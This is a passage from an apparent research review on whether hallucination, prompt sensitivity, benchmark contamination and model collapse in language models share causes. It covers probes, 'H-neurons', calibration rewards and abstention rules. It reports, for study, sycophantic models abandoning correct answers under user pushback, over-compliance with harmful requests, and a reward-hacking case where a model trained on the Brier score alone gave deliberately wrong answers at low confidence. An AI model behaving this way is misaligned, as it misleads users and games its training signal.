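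Qin and colleagues propose that all four factors work in the same way, by mainly stabilising simple interactions, those involving at most a third of the words. Complex interactions were the most sensitive to begin with, and none of the factors made them much more stable. The researchers suggest that models learn stable simple patterns more easily than stable complex ones.

The way the measure is calculated may explain part of this result. An interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ scores. If each score shifted by a small random amount, the interaction would typically shift by √(2ᵏ) times as much, or 2 times for two words and 32 times for ten. Complex interactions could therefore look unstable in any model, including one that had become more robust. Even if the proposed mechanism is right, it links four influences on one failure. The researchers didn't measure hallucination, so their results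 don't show whether the mechanism affects it.

### Effects of scale and post-training

Qin and colleagues found that assistants are less sensitive to prompts than base models. Post-training therefore seems able to worsen calibration and reduce prompt sensitivity at once. This counts against the damage to calibration as a common cause of both failures, because such a cause would make assistants more sensitive than base models.

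Post-training may make a model more stable by teaching it what kind of answer a prompt's format calls for. A base model has to infer that a list of lettered options calls for one letter, while an assistant has been trained on many such requests. A single solved example helps a lot, which fits this explanation because the example also shows what the task is.

Models can become more stable without hallucinating less. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided questions, whereas larger and more heavily post-trained models were much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. The latter were also more stable when the researchers rephrased a question, although their answers to some questions still depended on the wording.

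Those models are now old, and the increase in wrong answers was not an inevitable result of scale. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, so highly capable models can differ widely in how much they guess. Developers appear to have a lot of control over how often their models abstain.

Larger models also gain more from leaked test questions, so a larger model can be less sensitive to wording in general but have a more inflated score. Across models of different sizes, this would make the correlation between contamination and prompt sensitivity negative, even if contamination made each model more sensitive to the wording of the leaked questions.

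### Different weaknesses in the same models

Tests of several failures on the same models show similar divisions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports results for 100 school arithmetic problems and thousands of altered versions. The table gives each model's score out of 100, with more weight on versions with larger changes to the text. For unanswerable questions, the right response was to refuse or point out the problem.

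| Model | Original problems | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 76.8 |

Rewording lowered each model's score by less than 4 points and left their ranking unchanged. On unanswerable questions, however, the weakest model, Phi-4-mini, did best. The difference was greatest for impossible premises, which Phi-4-mini recognised 47% of the time and the other three only 7–8% of the time. All four models scored 92–95% at noticing missing information, so they did not lack a general ability to refuse.

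The instruction to return a final number may have encouraged the models to calculate an answer. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the answer, while GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps. But GPT-4o-mini scored about as low on impossible premises as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the format can't fully explain the low scores. GPT-4o-mini also graded the responses to unanswerable questions, and the paper doesn't describe a human check of its grades.

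Models can be sensitive to the prompt in several ways. GPT-4o-mini handled rewording well but lost 21 points when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences, which had no effect on the weaker Phi-4-mini. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) found another division between kinds of sensitivity when they tested 18 models on altered problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Some versions only renamed the variables, for example by calling a volume "surfacearea". Others changed the mathematical setting and the answer but kept the same overall method of proof.

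Accuracy fell after renaming and fell much more after a change of setting. Giving the models the opening of an expert's solution substantially improved their recovery from failures caused by renaming, but helped little with those caused by a new setting. The researchers conclude that renaming makes models stray from their own earlier solution, whereas a new setting makes them lose the plan of the proof. Only renaming tests prompt sensitivity, because changing the setting alters the meaning of the problem.

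Harder calculations may also explain part of the larger drop. In one problem about the shape of a buoy, the original answer is a simple ratio, 2√5/5, but the altered version requires solving a cubic equation.

A further kind of sensitivity is sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user who disagrees with it. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged their answers. Some challenges claimed authority or majority opinion, while others were emotional or simply repeated the doubt. None suggested a different answer. The published totals show how often each model changed answers that were originally right and originally wrong:

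| Model | TruthfulQA, right / wrong | MMLU, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 79% | 64% / 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% / 74% | 44% / 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% / 64% | 23% / 69% |

Wrong answers were less stable in every case, which fits the idea that lack of knowledge makes a model easier to sway. When the first answer was wrong, the user's objection was correct, so reconsidering was reasonable, though Pokharel and Agrawal treat these changes as a failure too. Abandoning a right answer is better evidence of sycophancy. An overall rate of changed answers combines both kinds of change, which makes it hard to compare models that differ in accuracy.

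A relation between two failures across models may not hold within a single model. Across the three models, higher accuracy went with fewer abandoned right answers, but Qwen showed the opposite pattern across languages. On TruthfulQA, it was most accurate in English (70%), where it abandoned 64% of its right answers, and least accurate in Japanese (60%), where it abandoned only 10%. Across all six languages, its accuracy and its rate of abandoning right answers correlated at about 0.7. This correlation is uncertain because the accuracy figures come from 100 questions per language and have margins of error of about 9 points, but the gap between 64% and 10% is too large to be due to chance.

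None of these studies measured all four failures in the same models. To do so, researchers would need models with known training data and would have to train a new generation on each model's output.

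## Evidence from inside the models

Test scores measure only a model's outputs, but researchers can also read and change every number that an open model calculates. If two failures have a common cause inside a model, changing the part responsible should affect both.

Language models consist of layers (Qwen2.5-7B has 28). For every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Attention heads in the layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. A neuron is one unit of that network. It calculates a single number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the hidden state.

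A linear probe uses these numbers to predict what the model will do. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, for instance that an answer is false. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and test them on new ones. They often report the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

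A probe can accurately predict a behaviour from activity that doesn't cause it. For example, neurons that respond to hard questions would predict false answers without contributing to them. To test for a cause, researchers change the activity while the model runs and check whether its answers change. They also need to make similar changes to other parts of the model for comparison, because disturbing almost any part can affect the answers.

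### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six models for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always answered falsely, without abstaining. For each neuron, they then measured:

contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of its layer's total output

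They trained a probe on these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they called H-neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in each model.

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, followed by the accuracy of a probe that used the same number of random neurons. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The last column covers questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap".

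| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
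| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

Half the responses in each test set were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%. On the three tests about real things, probes using H-neurons scored 7 to 20 points higher than probes using random neurons. On the test about invented things, the H-neuron probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, which is worse than guessing and undermines the claim that H-neurons detect every kind of hallucination. High scores on this test are also hard to interpret, because the only truthful response to a question about something invented is to abstain or object. A probe could therefore succeed just by distinguishing refusals from answers, which may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

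The probe provides limited evidence about prompt sensitivity because Gao and colleagues left out of its training set every question that a model answered correctly only some of the time. Rewording is most likely to change the result on those questions.

The same probes also performed better than chance on the base models, and post-training had changed the H-neurons less than most other neurons. Whatever the H-neurons respond to, their response seems to originate in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues theorize that hallucination also originates there.

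### A link to over-compliance

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They expected this to affect what they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. They measured how often the models accepted a question's false premise, as when asked about the colour of cats' feathers, followed misleading text in the prompt, or abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it. They also tested whether the models complied with harmful requests.

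Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the model gave in to doubt more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further.

These results suggest that hallucination and over-compliance share a mechanism, but the researchers didn't report whether scaling the H-neurons changed the rate of false answers to ordinary factual questions. They also chose the strength of the probe's penalty partly to preserve TriviaQA performance when the H-neurons were silenced. The test with misleading text measures a behaviour that is sometimes desirable. Its answer key marks the answer in the supplied text as correct, and Liu and colleagues' definition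 would count following the text as faithful under a policy that documents override everything else.

Over-compliance is also different from the other three failures. Giving in to a false premise or a user's objection is not prompt sensitivity, because the premise or objection changes the meaning of the conversation. Gao and colleagues did not test reworded questions, leaked questions or models trained on model-written text, so their experiments connect hallucination to a fifth failure, over-compliance, and not to any of the other three.

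### Other researchers test the neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again. For Gemma, the search selected between four and nine neurons on each test, and the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open.

The particular neurons seem to matter much less than the original paper implied. Across the three tests, 19 of the 22 neurons the researchers examined had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to make the probe keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the training examples can change which one it keeps. The probe often selected different neurons when it was refitted on resampled data, and no neuron was selected in all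 three tests.

A probe trained on one test still worked on the others. The TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The simplest explanation is that information about false answers is spread over many correlated neurons, and each probe uses a few of them.

Silencing the neurons had small effects. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, but silencing random neurons in the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, while silencing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues describe the effects as significant and beyond the random baseline, but they tested significance against normal operation, not against silencing random neurons.

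The drop in accuracy suggests that silencing these neurons didn't only reduce hallucination. But it doesn't show whether hallucination rose or fell, because the grader counted refusals as errors. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, silencing the neurons turned 24 right answers and 100 false answers into "I don't know". Accuracy would fall by 2.4 points even though the model hallucinated 100 fewer times. It would fall by the same amount if silencing them only turned 24 right answers into false ones. Damage to the model's general abilities could also explain the drop, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for it.

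The treatment of refusals may have affected detection too. The researchers labelled a question as hallucinated if none of ten responses contained the right answer, so ten refusals received the same label as ten false answers. Their probes may have partly learned to recognise refusals, which Gao and colleagues had excluded.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer between subjects. They trained probes on six kinds of question in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of question used for training and only 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has different mechanisms in different fields. But three of their six tests involve classifying the sentiment of financial news, judging whether an action is moral, and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't necessarily a hallucination. The results are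 so far compatible with a signal that transfers between tests of factual recall but not to other tasks.

Vaddi and Vaddi found that some of their probes did worse than guessing on new tasks, with an AUROC as low as 0.21, and they interpret this as evidence of opposing mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that a probe learned to recognise one answer, such as "yes". If most errors were "yes" answers on the training task and "no" answers on the new one, the probe's predictions would be backwards on the new task.

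Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. None of the factors significantly changed the hallucination rate, and silencing the neurons changed it by about 0.2 percentage points. This is the most direct test of whether the neurons cause false answers, and it produced no evidence that they do. The neurons may still influence over-compliance, which Vaddi and Vaddi did not measure.

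### Recognising a familiar name

There is better causal evidence about what determines whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few directions from a much larger list. A direction is a pattern across the whole hidden state, so it can capture information spread over many neurons.

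The researchers asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown ones. The direction for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the assistant version refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name direction could make the model invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The interventions were strong, about twice the normal size of the hidden state, but the experiments also included random directions for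 comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features, which are also directions, is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group and allow the model to answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays and strengthened the familiar-name features, the model named a random sport.

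This mechanism may explain one hallucination that the researchers did not induce. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The model apparently had enough information to recognise the name but not to answer the question. However, this is a single case, and other interventions had less effect than expected. For example, strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

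If the explanation is right, adding text about a person to the training data could increase false answers about that person, unless the text includes the fact that someone later asks for. The explanation also suggests a connection with prompt sensitivity, because a misspelled name can activate the unknown-name direction, so a small change in spelling might turn an answer into a refusal. Neither study measured how often this happens, or whether leaked test questions activate the same features.

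### Facts that follow a simple pattern

A model may also hallucinate more about some kinds of fact because of how it stores them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, studied relations such as the one between a landmark and its country. A relation is linear if one formula works for every pair:

object = W × subject + b

Here "subject" and "object" are the model's hidden states for the landmark and the country, and W and b are the same for every landmark. The researchers fitted the formula to three-quarters of the real pairs for each relation and tested it on the rest. Their linearity score measures how much closer the formula's output is to the direction of the true object than the subject's hidden state is. The score was 0.94 for a landmark's country but 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

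They then wrote 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as which country Tedoso Hall is in. The subjects were invented, so any definite answer counted as a hallucination. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlation between a relation's linearity and its hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.84, because there were only 15 relations.

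Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible answer about any subject, known or unknown. Among the questions about real subjects that the models answered, accuracy was also higher for more linear relations. Linearity might therefore help a model learn facts and also make it more likely to invent them.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Linear relations may also have fewer possible answers, or more predictable ones. A model can guess a country more easily than the name of an unknown executive, regardless of how it stores either fact. Adjusting for some statistics about the answers did not remove the correlation, but the researchers say they could not fully separate the two explanations. To test for a cause, they would have to change how a model represents a relation and see whether it hallucinated less.

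### Signs of a memorised test

Contamination also leaves traces inside a model. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's final prediction step to the hidden state at every layer to show how its answer to a mathematics problem develops. The model tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when it had probably memorised the problem. A small network trained on these patterns flagged 96% of the suspected leaked problems in Qwen2.5-7B and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. It flagged 63% of the suspected leaked problems after they were reworded and 20% after they were translated into French.

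The researchers then deliberately trained a model on a set of problems. As they let training adjust more parameters, the share of problems the model could complete word for word rose from 18% to 79%, and the share the detector flagged rose from 2% to 45%. Exposure therefore changes the internal signal, but the detector still missed more than half of the problems the model had trained on.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. They studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had gone through reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to good reasoning. Its scores on some older tests rose anyway, possibly because the training brought out answers it had already memorised. They reset part of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 20 to their earlier values. Accuracy on questions suspected of having leaked then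 fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva Math. It stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer test they treated as free of leaked questions. They found no comparable pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

It is less certain which questions had leaked. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the reinforcement learning and right afterwards. By that definition, the earlier model should have scored 0% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, but they report that it scored 78%. Some may have been borderline questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The two papers also disagree about Minerva Math, which He and colleagues used as a source of clean examples for the same base model.

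Neither team measured whether these signals also predict false answers to factual questions. The experiments with repeated facts give a reason to expect fewer false answers when the signals are present. The detector's partial success on reworded problems suggests that rewording a memorised problem does not completely stop the model from recognising it.

### Rewording and irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested whether errors and prompt sensitivity have the same internal signals. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, varying a detail that could not affect the answer. One problem, about kinetic energy, also mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always answered it correctly, but raising the area from 10 to 80 square metres cut the probability the model assigned to the right answer by almost two-thirds.

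The researchers called a set sensitive if the probability fell by at least 39%, and half of the 140 sets in their main analysis met this standard. A probe on the hidden state at layer 18 predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. After the researchers removed what a separate probe for right and wrong answers could explain, the AUROC was still 0.738. If the second probe measured correctness well, most of the signal for sensitivity in this model is separate from the signal for error, which is evidence against a single internal weakness causing both.

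Switching off four attention heads at layer 16 removed the effect in 20 of the most sensitive sets and often reversed it, so the heads may do more than pass on the irrelevant detail. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

Most of these problems test distraction more than rewording, because changing the floor area changes what the text means. Only 15 sets restated a quantity in different units, such as 200 watts and 0.2 kilowatts. The main analysis included five of them, and all five were sensitive.

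Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 32 of the same 140 sets, and Qwen was sensitive on 25 of those 32. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, both would be sensitive on only about 16 sets. Some of the sensitivity must therefore come from the problems themselves, as well as from differences between the models.

Rewording seems to disturb some layers more than others. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports that, in Llama3-8B-Instruct, paraphrases of an instruction changed the hidden states similarly in all but the earliest layers. *TokDrift* (2025), which compares code before and after changes that preserve its meaning, found that Qwen-32B's hidden states were most alike in the middle layers and less alike at the output. A model can therefore represent two wordings similarly and still respond to them differently.

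*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a case in which the wording of an instruction affected whether the model answered correctly. Asked to count ten repeated items, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 with the original instruction, 8 with two paraphrases and 10 with two others. Just before layer 26, the hidden state pointed to 10 for both the original instruction and one of the paraphrases that led to the right answer. Missing information can't explain the answer of 14, because the model had the right count and then lost it. The example links hallucination to prompt sensitivity, but only in one model and on one counting task.

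*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious attempt to connect hallucination with changes in the hidden state, but it has serious problems. The researchers added as many as 15 relevant or irrelevant passages to questions from TruthfulQA. As the text accumulated, six models hallucinated more and their hidden states moved further from where they had started. The paper calls this causal evidence, but adding text could have caused both changes separately. The added text also changes the content of the prompt, so the experiment does not test prompt sensitivity.

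The grading is doubtful too. From the seventh round onwards, two Qwen models and a Falcon model had the same scores for similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Answers from different models are very unlikely to get identical scores. The grader may have been scoring the added passages along with the answers. If so, the apparent rise in hallucination could come from the passages.

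### Changing one failure and measuring another

Researchers have made more progress in finding parts of a model that affect one failure than in showing that the same part affects two. The attention heads that Mishra and colleagues switched off were at layer 16 of a Qwen2.5 model, close to the layers that Yan and colleagues linked to memorised tests. This closeness is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because Yan and colleagues' result concerns feed-forward networks in a different model.

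The existing interventions could provide that evidence if researchers measured their effects on other failures:

| Intervention | Further measurement | Result that would suggest a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the H-neurons | Answers to reworded factual questions, with refusals counted separately | False answers and changes of answer both become rarer |
| Strengthen the unknown-name direction | Accuracy on leaked and new questions about the same people | The advantage on leaked questions shrinks |
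| Reset the layers that retrieve memorised answers | False answers to ordinary factual questions | The false-answer rate changes, with general ability intact |
| Switch off the heads that respond to irrelevant details | False answers to questions without such details | False answers become rarer |

Each experiment would also need a control with random changes of the same size. Otherwise, a general loss of ability could look like a shared mechanism, since a damaged model will do worse on many tests at once.

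To study model collapse, researchers would have to track internal signals over several generations of models. They could train a probe on the first model to detect false answers and then apply it to later generations, much as Gao and colleagues applied probes from assistants to base models. If models lose facts but still recognise the names, which the Karpathy example suggests is possible, later generations should give more false answers while their familiar-name signals stay strong. If the name signals fade along with the facts, later generations should decline to answer more often, at least until they lose the ability to follow instructions.

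## Whether one remedy helps several failures

Developers can reduce a failure without knowing which part of the model produces it, and the results are evidence about causes. A remedy that reduces two failures may have acted on a common cause, on one failure that was producing the other, or on the model's general capability. Two failures may also share a cause even if a remedy reduces only one of them. For example, teaching a model to say "I don't know" about rare facts would reduce hallucination, but it would not add those facts to the text the model writes for its successor, even if their rarity caused both the hallucination and the omission.

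Some remedies also reduce failures without making the model any better at answering questions. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, never change its answer when a question was reworded, and gain nothing from leaked test questions. Any test of a remedy therefore has to count correct answers too.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because developers choose between models using benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were false. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still pick o4-mini.

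Their solution is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a false answer costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

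L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error must be three points (the 2025 paper misprints this as two). If a model is 80% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected score is −0.6, so it should abstain. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 0.5 and nine points for 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. They also tested a simple remedy in which a model answers each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a penalty. The percentages of false answers are calculated from the published scores.

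| Model | Right answers, before → after | False answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed many more false answers than correct ones, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so the models would score worse on an ordinary leaderboard.

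Telling the models that each error would lose one point also helped without the consistency check. With that penalty applied to both scores, GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18 out of 100 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. They had therefore been guessing partly because the test did not appear to penalize errors. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

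The researchers also report that the remedy raised accuracy when they told the model there was no penalty. That comparison is less convincing because they changed the remedy for this condition. Instead of abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers, which it could also do on an ordinary benchmark.

Penalties for wrong answers do nothing about contamination, since a model that has memorised an answer can give it confidently and earn full marks. They may even increase that model's advantage over one that has not seen the question. On a question with four options, the second model, if it has no idea of the answer, averages 0.25 points by guessing under ordinary grading. With a three-point penalty, it should abstain and score zero. The model that memorised the answer gets one point either way, so its advantage grows from 0.75 points to 1.

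### Training that rewards calibration

Developers can put similar incentives into reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines correctness, which is 1 or 0, with the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p as its confidence, and that reward is then p². With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.2. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

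Without the correctness term, a model can earn the best possible reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a test in which this seems to have happened. Training on the Brier score alone cut accuracy from 9.3% to zero, while the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.51 to 0.05. The trained model was well calibrated despite being wrong every time, because it gave its answers a confidence of only about 5%. An improvement in calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has addressed the cause of false answers.

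Other methods reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents, using a Brier-shaped penalty and a reward for abstaining that adapts to the model's chance of being right. On three question-answering tests, it raised LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's average precision by 8.6 percentage points and its truthfulness score by 11.0. Removing either part of the reward lowered both measures.

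Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had models play a game in which they stated their confidence and received a score, then put a summary of each model's record into its prompt. This cut average calibration error across four models by 58% without retraining. But the models may have learned only to lower their confidence by a similar amount on every question, which reduces calibration error without helping them tell their true answers from false ones.

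### Calibration and rewording

If miscalibration causes both hallucination and prompt sensitivity, these methods should also make answers more stable when someone rewords the question. The reported gains are in accuracy, abstention and confidence, so they don't test that prediction. Two other studies tested rewording, but neither shows whether a model made fewer false statements.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. On types of distribution left out of training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. They also reworded the prompt in four ways, and the fine-tuned models did better with their worst wording than the original models did with their best. Since every wording led to output close to the same target, the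 outputs can't have differed much across wordings.

The training also made answers more varied when the models had to name a random city or animal, which might help preserve variety in synthetic data. But some models got worse at arithmetic. Matching a distribution is also a different skill from knowing whether a claim is true.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained models for stability and then checked their calibration. They studied guard models, which judge whether another model's reply is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The researchers generated paraphrases of each reply and trained six guard models to give every paraphrase the same score. Variation across paraphrases fell by about 58%, calibration error fell by up to 40%, and accuracy rose in five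 of the six models.

When the researchers used the average score of the paraphrases as the common score, the models often became more consistent by calling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The successful version used a more cautious common score when a few paraphrases had unusually high scores.

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the relationship runs both ways, because improving calibration also seemed to make the labels more stable, but this half of the claim is doubtful. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a fixed number. This can move a score towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so every reply keeps its label, and a paraphrase that changed the label before scaling still changes it afterwards. They measured the rate of changed labels separately for replies with confident and ambiguous scores. Scaling can move confidently safe replies,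 fewer than 1% of which had changed labels, into the ambiguous group. That would lower the ambiguous group's rate, which fell from 50% to 3% in the ShieldGemma models, even though no judgement had become more stable.

The other half of the claim still holds, since one kind of training improved both the stability and the calibration of guard models. However, these models classify text instead of stating facts, so the result does not link prompt sensitivity to hallucination.

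A model's stated confidence can depend on how the prompt is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence varied more when researchers reworded the request for a confidence rating than when they reworded the request for an answer. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger models. A remedy that relies on stated confidence may therefore be somewhat sensitive to the prompt too.

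### What to do when answers disagree

Disagreement between a model's answers can also be a sign of error. *Mapping from Meaning* compares six responses to one wording of a question with one response to each of six paraphrases. The responses to the paraphrases better indicated which answers were wrong. The model stays just as sensitive to wording, but a developer can use that sensitivity to catch errors.

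*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) turns the idea into a rule for abstaining. It gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1, for agreement across repeated responses, stability under rewording, and overlap with any documents supplied. The model abstains if:

1 − (agreement + stability + overlap) ÷ 3 > 0.55

The rule cannot detect a false answer that never changes. If a model names Rosa Parks every time, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did on the question about bus seats, it scores 1 for both agreement and stability. Even with no supporting document, the result is 0.33, so the model answers.

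Faghih and colleagues used paraphrases to recover right answers rather than to withhold doubtful ones. In self-paraphrasing, the model rewrites the question several times, reads its own versions and gives a single answer. They tested this on part of SimpleQA. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the change in percentage points if each false answer cancels one right answer.

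| Model | Right | False | Abstained | Right minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | −25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | +4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | −6.1 |
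| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | −18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | −26.7 |

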